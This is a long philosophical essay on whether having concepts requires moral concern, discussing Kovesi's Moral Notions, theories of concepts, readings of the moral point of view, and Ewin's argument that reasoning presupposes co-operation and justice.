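# Does Having Concepts Require a Moral Point of View?

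## What the question asks

Whether having concepts requires a moral point of view is a question for both moral philosophy and the philosophy of mind. It arises from a view about why people have concepts. On this view, people sort things into kinds, such as food and poison or murders and accidents, because doing so is useful to them, and nobody understands a concept without understanding what it is for. The Hungarian-born Australian philosopher Julius Kovesi (2004) developed this view for both moral and everyday concepts in *Moral Notions*, first published in 1967. If concepts serve needs and interests, a creature that has concepts presumably has needs and interests too, which raises the question of whether some of these must be moral.

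Suppose a creature, given the facts of a death, can always tell a killing for gain from an accident. It cares no more about the difference than most people care whether a pebble is granite or basalt. Does it have the concept of murder?

A good reason to answer yes is that the creature seems to be tracking just what Kovesi's own rough account says murder is, the intentional taking of an innocent person's life for personal gain or satisfaction. But R. E. Ewin and Alan Tapper, in their afterword to Kovesi's book, argue that someone who cannot see the connection between murder and wrongfulness will be unable to tell murders from accidental killings or justified self-defence. If they are right, the creature must at least see that murder is wrong. It might still not mind. Much of the dispute is about whether it is possible to see that something is wrong without minding that it is.

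### What it is to have a concept

Philosophers mostly agree that thoughts are made up of concepts, but they disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main accounts, and the case for saying that the indifferent creature has concepts differs under each.

In cognitive science, the usual account is that a concept is a mental representation that works rather like a word and combines with others to form beliefs. Someone who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy has a representation of Dave, one of Cathy and one of being taller. Defenders point out that people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, which is easy to explain if thoughts have parts that recombine. On this account, the creature has the concept of murder if it has a representation that stands for murders and forms part of beliefs such as "this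 was a murder". The account does not itself require the creature to care, but a further theory of what makes the representation stand for murders, and not merely for deaths that look a certain way, might.

Other philosophers, in a tradition that goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, take a concept to be an ability. To have the concept of a cat is to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett, who defended this view, objected that inner representations need explaining as much as spoken words do, since we still have to ask what gives them their meaning. Critics reply that the ability view explains little about how thinking proceeds. If we apply the view to the creature, the question shifts from what it can sort to what it can infer. The creature can presumably infer from "this was a murder" that somebody died, and perhaps that somebody did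 wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether it must also infer "I have a reason not to do the same". Those who build that inference into the ability make moral concern part of having the concept.

The remaining account draws on Gottlob Frege's notion of a sense, which is roughly a way of thinking of a thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, but the names have different senses, because a reader can learn something from being told that Orwell is Blair. Christopher Peacocke, who identifies concepts with senses, holds that two concepts are distinct if substituting one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. By this test, two creatures can sort things the same way and still think about them differently. A creature might find it trivial that killings for gain are killings for gain, but informative that killings for gain are murders. It would then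 have a concept that covers much the same deaths as the concept of murder, but lack the concept of murder itself. Opponents object that senses are abstract objects, outside the world of cause and effect, and that "grasping" them is a metaphor that needs explaining.

A philosopher could accept more than one of these accounts, holding, for instance, that concepts are mental representations distinguished by the senses they express. For arguments about morality, it is enough to start from a modest definition of a concept as an ability to sort things as being of a kind, where the sorting can be right or wrong and can figure in thought. The last two conditions are needed because things without concepts can also sort. Ewin and Tapper remark that sieves discriminate by size and plants react differently to different weather, but concepts belong to conscious beings that can consider the distinctions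 they draw and form purposes of their own. They see no obvious reason to suppose that only people, and not dogs and dolphins, meet this description.

They also distinguish recognising a thing from understanding what it is. A small child may recognise police officers by their uniforms without knowing what a police officer is. Likewise, if the creature picks out murders by some outward mark that happens to go with them, its perfect record doesn't show that it understands what murder is.

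Philosophers have a poor record of defining concepts, so we are unlikely to settle the matter by writing down the definition of murder and checking whether moral concern appears in it. Edmund Gettier attacked the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief in 1963, and philosophers have written dozens of papers since without agreeing on a replacement.

### Two senses of "moral interests"

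The phrase "moral interests" has two possible meanings. The first is moral concern, which is caring about moral matters or treating moral considerations as reasons. *The Nature of Morality*, a paper on what it takes to have a morality at all, gives a usable test for something close to this. A being has a morality if and only if the attitudes of others matter to it as such, and not merely for their causes or effects. Suppose a hiker wants to turn back at a difficult spot but carries on because her companions would despise her. Their attitudes influence her, but her carrying on is no sign of a morality, because what really moves her is her own wish not to be despised. Someone who tells a mountaineer the best route to the peak because the mountaineer wants to know it does show a morality, even if he also wanted to show off. The standard is low enough that a person who cares in this way only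 about members of her own tribe has a morality, though it may well be a defective one.

"Moral interests" can also mean interests that others morally ought to take into account. A newborn baby has such interests but no moral concern yet. The same paper also describes a person who refuses to kill an insect because she believes it would feel pain. She shows moral concern even if the insect can feel nothing and so has no interest in being spared pain.

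The indifferent creature may be able to suffer. If so, people have a reason not to torment it, whatever its attitude to murder. But the original puzzle is about what the creature must care about in order to think as it does, and its ability to suffer doesn't bear on that. The philosophical dispute over concepts is mostly about this kind of moral concern. The question of whose interests count morally comes up chiefly in discussions of animals, where some philosophers treat having concepts as a reason to give a creature moral consideration.

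### Claims that get run together

"Concepts require moral concern" can still mean several things, depending partly on which concepts it covers. The broadest version covers every concept, including those of a table and a tulip. A narrower version covers only the concepts people use about human life, such as promising, owning or doing something inadvertently. An even narrower one covers only moral concepts such as murder. The broadest version implies the narrower ones, but support for a narrower version does not establish a broader one. A proof that nobody can grasp murder without moral concern would not rule out a thoroughly callous creature having the concept of a table.

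The requirement of moral concern might apply to each person who uses a concept, or only to most members of the community that uses it. Ewin (1981), in *Co-operation and Human Values*, argues that human life is impossible without co-operation, and that co-operation is impossible unless the qualities people count as virtues are "at least fairly common". Even if an argument of this form succeeds, it does not show that any particular person who uses a concept must be just or kind, because a quality can be fairly common without being universal.

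Moral concern might also be needed at some stages and not others. Perhaps a person needs it to acquire the concept of murder but can keep the concept after ceasing to care, or perhaps a person needs it only to apply the concept to new cases. Ewin and Tapper give the example of a killer who hounds a man with a bad heart, hoping that the stress will kill him. A list of the usual methods, such as guns, knives and poison, does not help us decide whether this is murder. We have to understand why killings by those methods belong together, and the case for needing moral concern is strongest here.

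Combining three ranges of concept, two ways of distributing the concern and three stages gives eighteen claims. Each claim can be read in two ways, because "require" can mean that the alternative is inconceivable or only that human beings never manage it.

The opening case shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the creature grew up among people who care a great deal about murder, and learned to sort deaths by noticing which ones outraged them. If what it learned really is the concept of murder, then this one callous creature refutes the claim that every user of the concept must have moral concern. It may still be true that most of the community must have it, since without the outrage the creature would have had no pattern to learn. Refuting that claim would take a whole society of such creatures, with a concept of murder that none of them had borrowed from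 anyone who cared.

In a variant of this case, the creature judges stabbings and poisonings perfectly but takes the hounded man's death for an ordinary heart attack. Despite its indifference, it has kept the concept for familiar cases, at least on a generous view of what keeping a concept involves. But its indifference may well be what stops it from applying the concept to unfamiliar ones.

In the original version, this failure cannot occur because the creature never sorts a case wrongly. Someone who believes that each user needs concern to deal with new cases must therefore say either that such a creature is impossible or that sorting every case correctly is not enough to have the concept. Evidence can bear on the first claim, since some real people seem to lack moral concern and we can examine how they judge. Further success at sorting could not refute the second claim, which rests on a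 theory of what concepts are, and that theory needs defending.

### The moral point of view

The point of view of a concept is the set of needs, interests or purposes that explain why the concept groups the things it does. The moral point of view is the one from which people form moral concepts. Kovesi relied on the phrase but deliberately did not explain what this point of view is. In *Kovesi's Moral Point of View*, Ewin takes it to be the point of view of members of a species who have to get on together and have the qualities of character that let them do so.

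Ewin also notes that a point of view can be open to anybody without everybody taking it up. Someone who finds chess boring can still know what checkmate is, and someone who does not take up the moral point of view may likewise know what murder is. Showing that people formed a concept from the moral point of view therefore does not show that everyone who uses the concept takes up that point of view.

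Kurt Baier gave the best-known account of the moral point of view in a 1954 article and a 1958 book. His account is older than Kovesi's book and much more demanding than Ewin's account. Nielsen (1999) quotes the main formulations in *Moral Point of View Theories*. In 1954 Baier wrote that people take the moral point of view when they regard the rules of their group's morality as designed to regulate the behaviour of persons who are all "equally important 'centres'" of desires, needs and aims. In 1958 he described it as the standpoint of an independent, impartial and dispassionate observer, and held that moral rules must be for the good of everyone alike.

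Baier also set formal conditions on moral rules. Bernard Gert (2005) explains in *Baier, Kurt (1917–)* that for Baier these rules must be universally teachable, so they cannot involve concepts that some normal adults lack. People must therefore share certain concepts before they can have moral rules in Baier's sense, but this is no evidence that having those concepts requires morality.

Baier's reading is easy to adopt without noticing, since writers often use "moral point of view", "impartial point of view" and "impersonal point of view" more or less interchangeably, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of impartiality. Bloomfield (2019), in *Moral Point of View*, sorts the many other readings by an ambiguity in the word "moral". In the descriptive sense, a moral point of view is any set of principles for how to live that has final authority in a person's life,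 so both Gandhi and Hitler had one. The normative sense adds a substantive requirement, most often a regard for how one's conduct affects others. Philosophers disagree about what that requirement should be. Kant appealed to practical reason from a universal perspective, Hume to sympathy and Bentham to utility, while Stephen Darwall appeals to the equal standing of persons to make claims on one another and hold one another responsible.

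Bloomfield illustrates the difference with a free rider who always pursues his own interest and wants everybody else to be honest and altruistic because that makes them easier to exploit. He has a moral point of view in the descriptive sense, though a despicable one, but he has none on the usual normative accounts. Bloomfield thinks the descriptive reading is better for debate because it does not exclude opponents before the argument starts. But it is too permissive for the question about concepts. If any rule of life counts, the indifferent creature can meet the requirement by living for its own comfort, and the claim that concepts require a moral point of view no longer implies much about moral concern.

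Baier's version has the opposite problem. Nielsen, who was once a moral-point-of-view theorist himself, reports the common objection that Baier mistook the outlook of modern liberal morality for morality as such. Aristotle, Nietzsche and the Icelanders of the sagas did not share that outlook. Some critics go further and hold that there is no single moral point of view, only the outlooks of different societies. Nielsen suggests that a defender could limit the account to liberal societies, much as John Rawls came to do with his theory of justice. But the limited account would be of little use to anyone who wants to connect morality with concepts in general. A society of slave-owners could have a working concept of murder while denying that all persons are equally important, so having the concept cannot require accepting equal importance. Ewin's account requires less than impartiality but more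 than a rule of life, which makes it a better candidate for what having concepts might actually require.

### The main positions

Kovesi holds that every concept has a point of view, but that only some concepts have a moral one. Ewin goes further and argues that reasoning depends on co-operation and co-operation on a sense of justice, so that moral reasons underlie reasoning itself. Philosophers who write about thick concepts, such as *cruel* and *brave*, which describe and evaluate at once, disagree over whether an outsider can understand them without sharing the outlook they express. Philosophers of moral perception debate whether noticing that someone is in pain differs from noticing the pain as something that matters morally. Rationalists argue that any agent who acts for reasons is already committed to morality, whatever that agent cares about. Others argue that the difference between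 using a concept correctly and merely seeming to can exist only in a community, so having concepts might also depend on the moral ties that hold a community together. Psychopaths are the closest real examples of the indifferent creature, and researchers disagree about how much of the moral vocabulary they understand. Some philosophers hold that having concepts gives a creature interests that count morally, which could be true of an animal that has no moral concern.

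## Kovesi: every concept has a point of view, but not always a moral one

Kovesi starts with a non-moral example, the table. People sit with their knees bent at roughly a right angle, so they need flat surfaces at a convenient height for writing on and for holding their cups. They make furniture that meets this need and call it a table. Inspecting a table reveals its hardness, smoothness and colour, but no further quality of being a table, and some philosophers have concluded that we must build the concept out of the qualities we perceive. Kovesi thinks this is wrong both historically and logically, because people would never have made tables without the need, and nobody can understand what a table is without understanding that need.

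He then argues that the concept of murder has the same structure but differs in the kind of need behind it. If he is right, we can ask what someone must want, or understand others to want, in order to have a given concept.

### Formal and material elements

Kovesi borrows the terms "material elements" and "formal element" from Aristotle. The material elements of a table are all the ways it can vary and still be a table. It can be wood or iron, round or square, and have three legs or four. The formal element is whatever explains why people call such different objects tables and don't call other things tables.

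Stabbing, poisoning, strangling and pushing someone off a cliff are also material elements of murder, and the list grows as people think of new methods. The formal element is what makes them all murders. Kovesi first states it in his rough account of murder, on which the killer acts for personal gain or satisfaction. He later explains why these acts are grouped together. People need to blame and discourage certain acts, so they picked out the features that make a killer liable to blame.

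Someone could know the rough account without knowing the purpose. Suppose a man kills a stranger for a political cause and gets neither profit nor satisfaction from it. By the rough account, this is not murder, but a person who understands why we class killings for gain together will probably call it murder and revise the account. Kovesi allows for this, since he warns that a formal element can't always be defined once and for all. So when he claims that a user of a concept needs its formal element, we should take him to mean the reason for the grouping, which a creature that had only memorised the formula for murder would not yet have.

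No list of material elements entails that something is a table. The list has no end, and there is no rule for how many of the items must be present. The same goes for murder, because "he drove a knife into her" may describe a surgeon. In geometry, by contrast, once we know the angles of a four-sided figure, we know whether it is a rectangle. Adding a premise such as "whatever has four legs and a flat top at such-and-such a height is a table" would not solve the problem, because it would include some stools and exclude future designs of tables.

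Kovesi cares about this gap because moral philosophers had treated it as peculiar to moral language. David Hume told his readers to examine a wilful murder from every side and try to find the vice in it. He thought they would find it only when they looked inward and found a feeling of disapproval. Kovesi replies that by Hume's standards they should not have found the murder either. They would have seen a man pushing sharp steel into a space that another man occupied, and the other man collapsing. If our failure to perceive vice showed that vice was only a feeling, our failure to perceive murders and tables would show the same about them. Kovesi thinks we know that an act is murder in the way we know that an object is a table, and that neither is just a matter of perceiving.

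Colour words are an exception. Two boxes can be alike in every respect except that one is yellow, but nothing can be exactly like a table in every other respect and fail to be a table. Kovesi says we don't need a formal element to explain how people apply the word "yellow", because a visible similarity is enough. He concedes that a follower of Wittgenstein might rightly insist that people need some reason to talk about colours at all. "Every concept has a point of view" is therefore true of yellow only in a weak sense. People have a reason for having the concept, but that reason doesn't help them decide which things are yellow.

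### Going on to new cases

Most concepts are unlike yellow in this respect. Suppose I reach for the salt and knock over a teapot that I couldn't reasonably have been expected to notice. The next day I jump back from a wave and crush a sandcastle. I did both things inadvertently, though they look nothing alike. To find a third example, we have to look for harm that someone caused as a by-product of doing something else, in circumstances that excuse it, rather than for teapots or sudden movements.

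Kovesi imagines that cavemen once lacked the concept of inadvertence and roughly treated anyone who spilled water on the campfire. In his story, they began to form the concept when they realised that they were not responsible for everything their bodies caused. Ewin and Tapper add that someone who does not think in terms of responsibility won't see why it matters that I was reaching for the salt, and will have trouble telling inadvertence from carelessness.

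Non-moral examples work the same way. Custard is dirt on a waistcoat but not on a plate, and sand is dirt on a lens but not on a beach. No amount of looking at custard would teach us what else counts as dirt.

This is also Kovesi's complaint about Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, on which overlapping similarities connect the things we call games, without a feature common to all of them. Football resembles tennis because both use a ball, and tennis resembles chess because two people can play it. But armies bombarded cities with cannonballs, and a duel also takes two people, yet neither is a game. Any two things are similar in some way, so we need to know which similarities matter. The objection is good if Wittgenstein meant to explain why we group games together, but it has less force if he only meant to warn philosophers against assuming that all games must share a feature.

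Kovesi coins the word "recognitors" for the features by which people pick out instances of a concept. In his example, a teacher draws figures on a blackboard, some with a small pointed projection, and calls those "taks", a made-up word. The pupils can soon sort new figures correctly, but Kovesi denies that they know what "tak" means, because they have learned a recognitor and nothing about what the word is for.

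Suppose a meteorologist discovers that a certain phenomenon always occurs five minutes after a cloud with a pointed projection appears. He calls such clouds taks. If he later finds that clouds with a hole through them precede the same phenomenon, he will say there are two types of tak, although they look different. He can extend the concept because he knows he wants it for prediction.

Tapper, in *Kovesi on natural world concepts and the theory of meaning*, applies this to water. A waiter who brings a glass of ice cubes has not brought a glass of water, even though ice is H2O. Chemists count heavy water as water, although its hydrogen is a different isotope. Tapper concludes that we have two concepts of water, one belonging with food and drink and the other with chemistry. Diners and chemists count different things as water because they use the concepts for different purposes.

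Kovesi is probably too hard on the pupils. They can be wrong about whether a figure is a tak, and they can think that there were three taks on the board this morning. That is enough to have a concept by the modest definition. Kovesi half concedes the point, since he allows that the pupils have learned the rules for one activity, answering the question "Is this a tak?" So their concept does serve an interest, if only in satisfying the teacher. But if that is enough, the interests that concepts require can be very slight.

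### No descriptive point of view

Many philosophers of Kovesi's day divided language into descriptive terms, which report facts, and evaluative terms, which express an attitude to the facts or a decision about them. The most prominent philosopher Kovesi argued against was R. M. Hare, who taught him at Oxford. Kovesi agrees that moral concepts differ from others, but he denies that the others are purely descriptive. People describe things from legal, scientific, functional, prudential and moral points of view, but never from "the descriptive point of view", because they always want the facts for some reason. Even botanists and geologists, who try to make their concepts follow the patterns in nature, have a reason for doing so.

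If a gardener calls a substance fertiliser and we ask him to describe it, "brown powdery stuff" is a poor answer, because we want the facts that bear on whether it is fertiliser. If a witness says she saw a murder and we ask what happened, "he moved his arm very fast" is also a poor answer. We are not asking for neutral facts with the evaluation taken out in either case.

Kovesi counts making inventories, along with buying and selling, among the activities that shape our concepts of furniture. On his view, then, even someone who lists the contents of a room describes it from a point of view. He got a parallel example from his supervisor, J. L. Austin. Before anyone manufactured levers, any bar that would do the job was a lever. Once shops began to sell them, an assistant could no longer satisfy a customer with a piece of metal from the backyard.

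Ewin and Tapper respond to the objection that a person may simply be curious about what is there. They answer that people have an interest in how the world is independently of them, and that the natural sciences serve this interest. This saves Kovesi's claim but makes it easier to satisfy. If curiosity counts as an interest, a creature may need only curiosity to have a great many concepts.

Wittgenstein made a similar connection in section 570 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), remarking that concepts lead us to make investigations, and that they express our interest and direct it. Kovesi barely mentions Wittgenstein, but Philippa Foot guesses in her foreword to Kovesi's book that he had thought hard about the *Investigations* before writing his own. The meteorologist fits both parts of Wittgenstein's remark, since he forms the concept of a tak because he wants to predict something,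 and then looks for other clouds that give the same warning.

A concept can direct the attention of someone who learned it from other people without expressing that person's interests. A clerk in a homicide court soon learns to ask whether the killer meant to do it and whether the victim had attacked him first. The concept of murder directs the clerk's attention to these facts even if he has no interest of his own in preventing murders. When Wittgenstein writes that concepts express "our" interest, he isn't committed to saying that every user shares it.

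### Concepts and practices

The philosopher Bernard Harrison explains concepts by the practices in which people use them, a theory he worked out with Patricia Hanna in *Word and World* (2004). He spent 1978 at Kovesi's university in Perth and talked with him regularly. Tapper's *From Meaning to Morality in Kovesi and Harrison* describes the two steps by which, on Harrison's theory, a concept relates to the world. First, the practice of measuring determines which facts are relevant to how long a thing is, and someone who has the concept of length knows which facts these are. Only then can that person apply the concept to a particular plank and find out whether it is two metres long.

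Hanna and Harrison use this account to argue that a word need not stand for a category that already exists in the world. The world contains planks, but people invented measuring. They also deny that our concepts cut us off from reality, since people who measure planks are dealing with real planks. They call this combination of views "relative realism". On this view, concepts also come in families. If I deny that it is sunny, I imply that it is cloudy, or night-time, or one of a few other things, but I imply nothing about whether it is Thursday.

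If concepts belong to practices, a person can use a concept without caring about the purpose it serves. An apprentice who holds one end of the tape and reads off the lengths is taking part in measuring, even if he doesn't care how long anything is. Someone must have a use for the measurements, or the practice would die out, but it need not be the apprentice. If moral concepts belong to the practices of blaming and excusing, an indifferent creature might take part in those practices in the same way.

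### What marks moral concepts

Kovesi uses another invented word to explain how people form moral and social concepts. A bus conductor prints a fivepenny ticket for a passenger who wanted a fourpenny one. He has to account for every ticket, so he keeps it and later gives it to someone who asks for a fivepenny fare. By then the ticket has expired, and when an inspector boards the bus, the conductor has to explain. He tells the story in the canteen, other conductors have similar stories, and after some years they have a word for it, "misticket".

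If only conductors use the word "misticket", it is just a name for a nuisance. If the inspectors join the discussion and agree that such mistakes are excusable, a conductor can excuse himself by saying that there is a misticket at the back, even if he is inarticulate or the inspector dislikes him. If the conductors and inspectors had instead agreed that such mistakes are inexcusable, anyone who used the word would be admitting to inefficiency. In both cases the concept covers only what any conductor might experience and leaves out details peculiar to one conductor's story. This is what Kovesi means when he writes that people form concepts from the point of view of anyone.

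Kovesi explicitly warns against assuming that anyone who uses a public language has already agreed to be impartial. People form concepts from anyone's point of view because other people must be able to use the same words, not for the sake of fairness. Tapper and Mooney point out in *Introduction* that even highly specialised concepts meet this condition, so it does not distinguish moral concepts from others. Ewin and Tapper give the example of a collector of nineteenth-century matchboxes, whose categories any other collector could adopt. Collectors can share a language for sorting matchboxes without taking a moral point of view. Whether a creature that had always lived alone could have concepts is a separate dispute.

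According to Kovesi, moral concepts are distinctive because they are about ourselves as beings who follow rules. They are "public twice over" because anyone must be able to use them and they must concern features that anyone's life might have. Our interests therefore enter into them twice. A meteorologist's interests lead him to pick out certain clouds, but the clouds have no interests. The conductors' and inspectors' interests lead them to form the concept of a misticket, and those same interests are part of what the concept is about.

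Moral concepts give us rules for behaviour as well as for thought. A better classification of clouds changes how we think about clouds but doesn't change the clouds, whereas people who have the concept of murder can regulate their own conduct by it. Hume compared a man who kills his father with a sapling that outgrows and destroys its parent tree. Kovesi replies that if oak trees had formed the concept of parricide, their lives would be governed by rules as well as by the laws of nature.

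Kovesi's boldest claim is that without moral concepts "there would be nothing left of their subject matter". By contrast, clouds would still form if nobody had the concept of a tak. People would surely go on stabbing one another whatever concepts they had, but the bus example suggests a narrower reading of the claim. If the conductors and inspectors never reach agreement, he says, conductors cannot make mistickets, although they will continue to print wrong tickets. Likewise, the stabbings would continue but none of them would be a murder. This is convincing for promises, since nobody can make a promise if nobody has the idea of one. It is less convincing for cruelty, since a guard who torments a prisoner for fun seems to be cruel whether or not anyone has a concept of cruelty. Either way, the claim is that moral life depends on moral concepts, which gives us no reason to think that a creature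 needs them to think about clouds.

These marks do not separate moral concepts from all others. "Clever", "learned" and "consistent" are also about ourselves as rule-following beings, and they are not necessarily moral. Kovesi admits that drawing this line would require investigating the moral point of view, which he declines to do. He complains that readers expect any contribution to moral philosophy to settle all the main problems at once, including the foundation of morality. He had written about the logic of moral concepts and did not want anyone to mistake that for an account of the moral point of view. That logic could not supply such an account, because it is largely the same for concepts like "table" and "tulip".

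Kovesi calls a concept moral because people form it from the moral point of view, so the claim that moral concepts need that point of view is nearly true by definition. Since he doesn't say what that point of view is, we learn little from the claim about what a creature must be like to have moral concepts.

### Complete and incomplete concepts

Some concepts group together acts that differ morally. Killing covers executions, accidents and even, as Ewin and Tapper observe, the use of antibiotics. To separate the wrongful killings from the rest, we have to add the word "wrong". Kovesi calls murder a complete concept because people formed it wholly from the moral point of view and left out killings that are not wrong. Calling a murder wrong only reminds people why we have the concept.

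Lying is a harder case. If somebody asks whether it is wrong to utter sounds, the natural answer is that it depends. The same is true of making a false statement, because a tutor may make one to set the class a problem. If the speaker also intends to deceive, he is lying, and most people will say that this is wrong, though they may hesitate when a maniac comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is hiding. Kovesi therefore treats lying as an incomplete or "open" concept, which specifies that the speaker means to deceive but not what the deception is for. He is not entirely consistent, since in an earlier passage he lists lying beside murder as a fully developed moral concept.

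An incomplete moral concept is still a moral one. A lie, for example, is wrong unless further facts justify it, whereas a false statement is neither right nor wrong until we know more.

Suppose we had a term, "saving deceit", for deceiving someone to save a life. It would cover sending the maniac the wrong way, dressing the victim as an old woman, and pushing a wardrobe in front of the door. If people stopped calling such acts lies, "lying is wrong" would no longer need exceptions, and lying would be a complete concept. Kovesi thinks this has already happened with promises, because we have the word "threat". We call "I promise to hit you on the head" a threat rather than a promise, so we can say without qualification that promises ought to be kept.

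The new vocabulary would not make any act better or worse. If it was right to mislead the maniac, it was right before anyone coined the term. People also cannot excuse themselves by inventing flattering words for what they do. A conductor who resells tickets from the used-ticket box cannot turn them into mistickets by calling them that, because he does not set the rules for the word on his own.

Kovesi also observes that we can say "this is a lie, but go ahead and tell it", whereas we cannot say "this is prejudice, but go ahead and maintain it". His reason is that any good ground for treating people differently would show that the treatment was not prejudice to begin with. So nobody can justify an act while admitting that it is prejudiced. This does not show that anyone who has a complete moral concept must be moved by it. The indifferent creature isn't trying to justify anything, and it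 can agree that a killing was murder, and therefore wrong, and remain unmoved. If there is something incoherent about that, the distinction between complete and incomplete concepts does not reveal it.

### Having a need and understanding it

Someone can use a concept without sharing the need that led people to form it. People presumably formed the concept of poison because they needed to avoid swallowing poisonous things. A poisoner has the same concept, and may have an expert command of it, but uses it to get others to swallow them.

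Kovesi usually writes as if having a concept requires only understanding the need behind it, not having that need oneself. He writes that nobody can understand what a table is without understanding the need for tables. A creature that never sat down could understand that need by watching people eat. He also expects later generations of bus staff to learn the word "misticket" from their colleagues without repeating the original arguments.

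Kovesi also describes using a concept from outside. The Romans had different needs and customs from ours, so they could have used our word "table" only in inverted commas, to mean what some people elsewhere call tables. A creature without moral concern might use "murder" in the same way, to mean what people call murder.

Perhaps each user must at least grasp the need, since otherwise she could not apply the concept to new cases. Kovesi imagines telling children never to touch small white objects like this one, while pointing to an aspirin, and adding "except when Daddy gives you one". A child who follows the rule will be safe from the aspirin, but the rule won't help her with a bottle of red liquid. She has learned a recognitor and does not yet know what medicine is. But there are many degrees of understanding between hers and a pharmacist's. Kovesi notes that the law has standardised some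 moral concepts, and a person could recognise many standard cases of murder before needing to know what the concept was for. His argument shows that full command of a concept requires a grasp of its point, but not that people with a weaker grasp lack the concept.

When Ewin and Tapper argue that someone who cannot see the connection between murder and wrongfulness will misapply the concept, they too are asking for understanding, and they don't add that the person must care about the wrong. Their remarks on motivation fit this reading. They say that the concept of murder presupposes that people care about their own survival and have social dispositions, but that a suicidal psychopath's brutal killings are still murders even if he lacks these motives. This shows only that other people can apply the concept to his killings, not that he could apply it himself. Still, it suggests that Ewin and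 Tapper look for the relevant motives in people generally rather than in every individual.

One passage in *Moral Notions* seems to require more of each user. Kovesi writes that if he did not disapprove of a child's murdering his father, he would not understand the notion of parricide. But he calls this disapproval a rational activity and treats people's emotions about such tragedies as irrelevant. He may mean only that a person who understands parricide must count it as wrong, which an indifferent creature can do. He may instead mean that the person must also treat its wrongness as a reason not to do it, in which case the indifferent creature lacks the concept. The passage fits either reading, but the stronger one would be easier to defend if, as John McDowell later suggested, nobody could keep judging unfamiliar cases correctly without some sympathy for the concern behind the concept.

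### A creature with no moral concepts

Even on the stronger reading, Kovesi's theory requires moral concern only for moral concepts. Intelligent beings who forecast the weather, build bridges and cook, but never blame or excuse one another, would still have concepts with points of view, such as those of prediction and construction. Kovesi holds that a concept incorporates only the features relevant to its purpose, and that features grouped for engineering do not support any moral conclusion when grouped that way. He compares kinds of description to ways of cooking eggs. We make both fried and scrambled eggs out of eggs, but we cannot make scrambled eggs out of fried ones. Likewise, an engineer's description and a moral description may draw on some of the same facts, but nobody reaches the moral one by starting from the engineer's. So these beings could understand bridges perfectly well without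 having any moral concepts.

Kovesi's cavemen are weaker evidence for this than they seem. They had no concept of inadvertence, but they treated the man who put out their fire roughly, so they probably had some notion of blame. The example shows at most that people can lack a particular moral concept while having plenty of others. It leaves open whether a community could share a language, teach it to its children and reason together without any moral concepts. Kovesi's account of how concepts work does not rule this out, but Ewin's argument from co-operation is meant to.

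## Ewin: reasoning needs co-operation, and co-operation needs justice

Ewin argues in *Co-operation and Human Values* that nobody could give or accept reasons unless people generally had a sense of justice, by which he means a readiness to accept mutual limits and to treat them as reasons for acting. Suppose that two of the beings who build bridges but never blame one another disagree about where to put a pier. One points out that the riverbed is soft on the north side, and the other agrees to move the pier. They seem to have reasoned together without any moral concepts, which Ewin thinks is impossible even when the reasons are about riverbeds.

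Ewin was a colleague of Kovesi's in Perth. Tapper and Mooney list Ewin's book among three from around 1980 that took a Kovesian approach to ethics, but its main claim goes well beyond anything in *Moral Notions*. Ewin says in his preface that none of the people he thanks, including Kovesi, agrees with very much of what he says.

### Reasons and wants

Many philosophers of the period held that a fact gives someone a reason only when combined with something he wants. Ewin uses A. I. Melden's example of a driver who stops at the kerb and tells his companion that there is a restaurant nearby. The driver's remark explains the stop only if he wants something there, presumably food. On this theory, facts are neutral, ends come from wants, and we can use reasoning to criticise only the means. Ewin objects that a man who enjoys torturing children, and can do it undetected, would then have good reason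 to do it, and no fact we could tell him would give him a reason to change.

Ewin doubts the assumption, made by some philosophers, that self-interest at least gives everyone a reason. A man who hears that he could profit by betraying his best friend may take offence and reply that the profit is no reason at all to do it, not merely a reason that loyalty outweighs. He may be mistaken, but his opponents need an argument to show it.

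Ewin holds that needs and wants matter earlier, when people form concepts. He invents the word "clob" for anything five miles north-north-east of Ayers Rock. We could stipulate whether a passing camel train is a clob and, if so, whether it stops being one when it moves on. But because nobody has any use for clobs, our answers would not help us answer the next question.

People formed the concept of boredom, by contrast, partly to guide action. Part of the point of the concept is that people generally want to avoid boredom, so "because it's boring" does not explain why someone is reading a book, unless he adds that he is doing penance. The concept of murder guides action in a similar way. If a killing would be murder, that is a reason not to do it, whatever the would-be killer wants, because people could not live together unless they generally accepted such reasons. Ewin adds that the survival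 of society explains why people have the concept, but is not itself the reason for sparing the victim, since society survives many murders.

None of this yet applies to the bridge-builders, who have no concept of murder and apparently don't need one to discuss piers. Ewin needs to show that reasoning about any subject depends on justice.

### The argument in steps

His central argument is in the sixth chapter of the book:

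1. People have the concept of a reason in order to explain and justify what they do. They want to know why somebody acted and whether he should have, because the answers affect what they do next.
2. Explaining and justifying are activities between people. Someone who has only himself to satisfy can do whatever he likes. He can justify an action to himself only by standing back and judging it as he would judge another person's.
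3. These activities need shared concepts, especially the ones that people use as standards for action, and shared concepts need a shared life.
4. The interests of people who share a life will clash, and coercion cannot be the only way of settling the clashes.
5. The alternative to coercion is co-operation, in which people accept limits on what they may do and rely on others to accept them too.
6. A willingness to accept mutual limits shows a sense of justice.
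7. Reasoning therefore presupposes a community whose members mostly have a sense of justice and treat considerations of justice as reasons.
8. Since all other reasons depend on this background, reasons of justice take precedence over them.

Ewin accepts that a person can reason alone, even in solitary confinement, provided he reasons in ways he could also use with others. Ewin connects this with consistency, since a reason for one person is a reason for anyone similar in a similar position. He infers that anyone really reasoning about what to do must be impartial and give himself no special weight.

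Consistency does not require justice. An egoist can agree that everybody else has as much reason to pursue their own interests as he has to pursue his. He treats like cases alike, but he isn't just. So Ewin also needs his claims about community, whereas philosophers such as Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard start instead from what any single agent must accept.

His claim about coercion rests on a thought experiment taken from Thomas Hobbes, who imagined people living in a "state of nature" without government. Ewin takes away co-operation as well. He points out that people could not then even keep to themselves and their own possessions, because nobody has possessions without shared rules about property. Everyone has to sleep, but people could not take turns to stand guard, because that would be co-operation. Parents would have no reason to treat their children as anything but weak enemies.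 Human beings who lived like this would die out within a generation, so people must have some way of settling disputes other than coercion.

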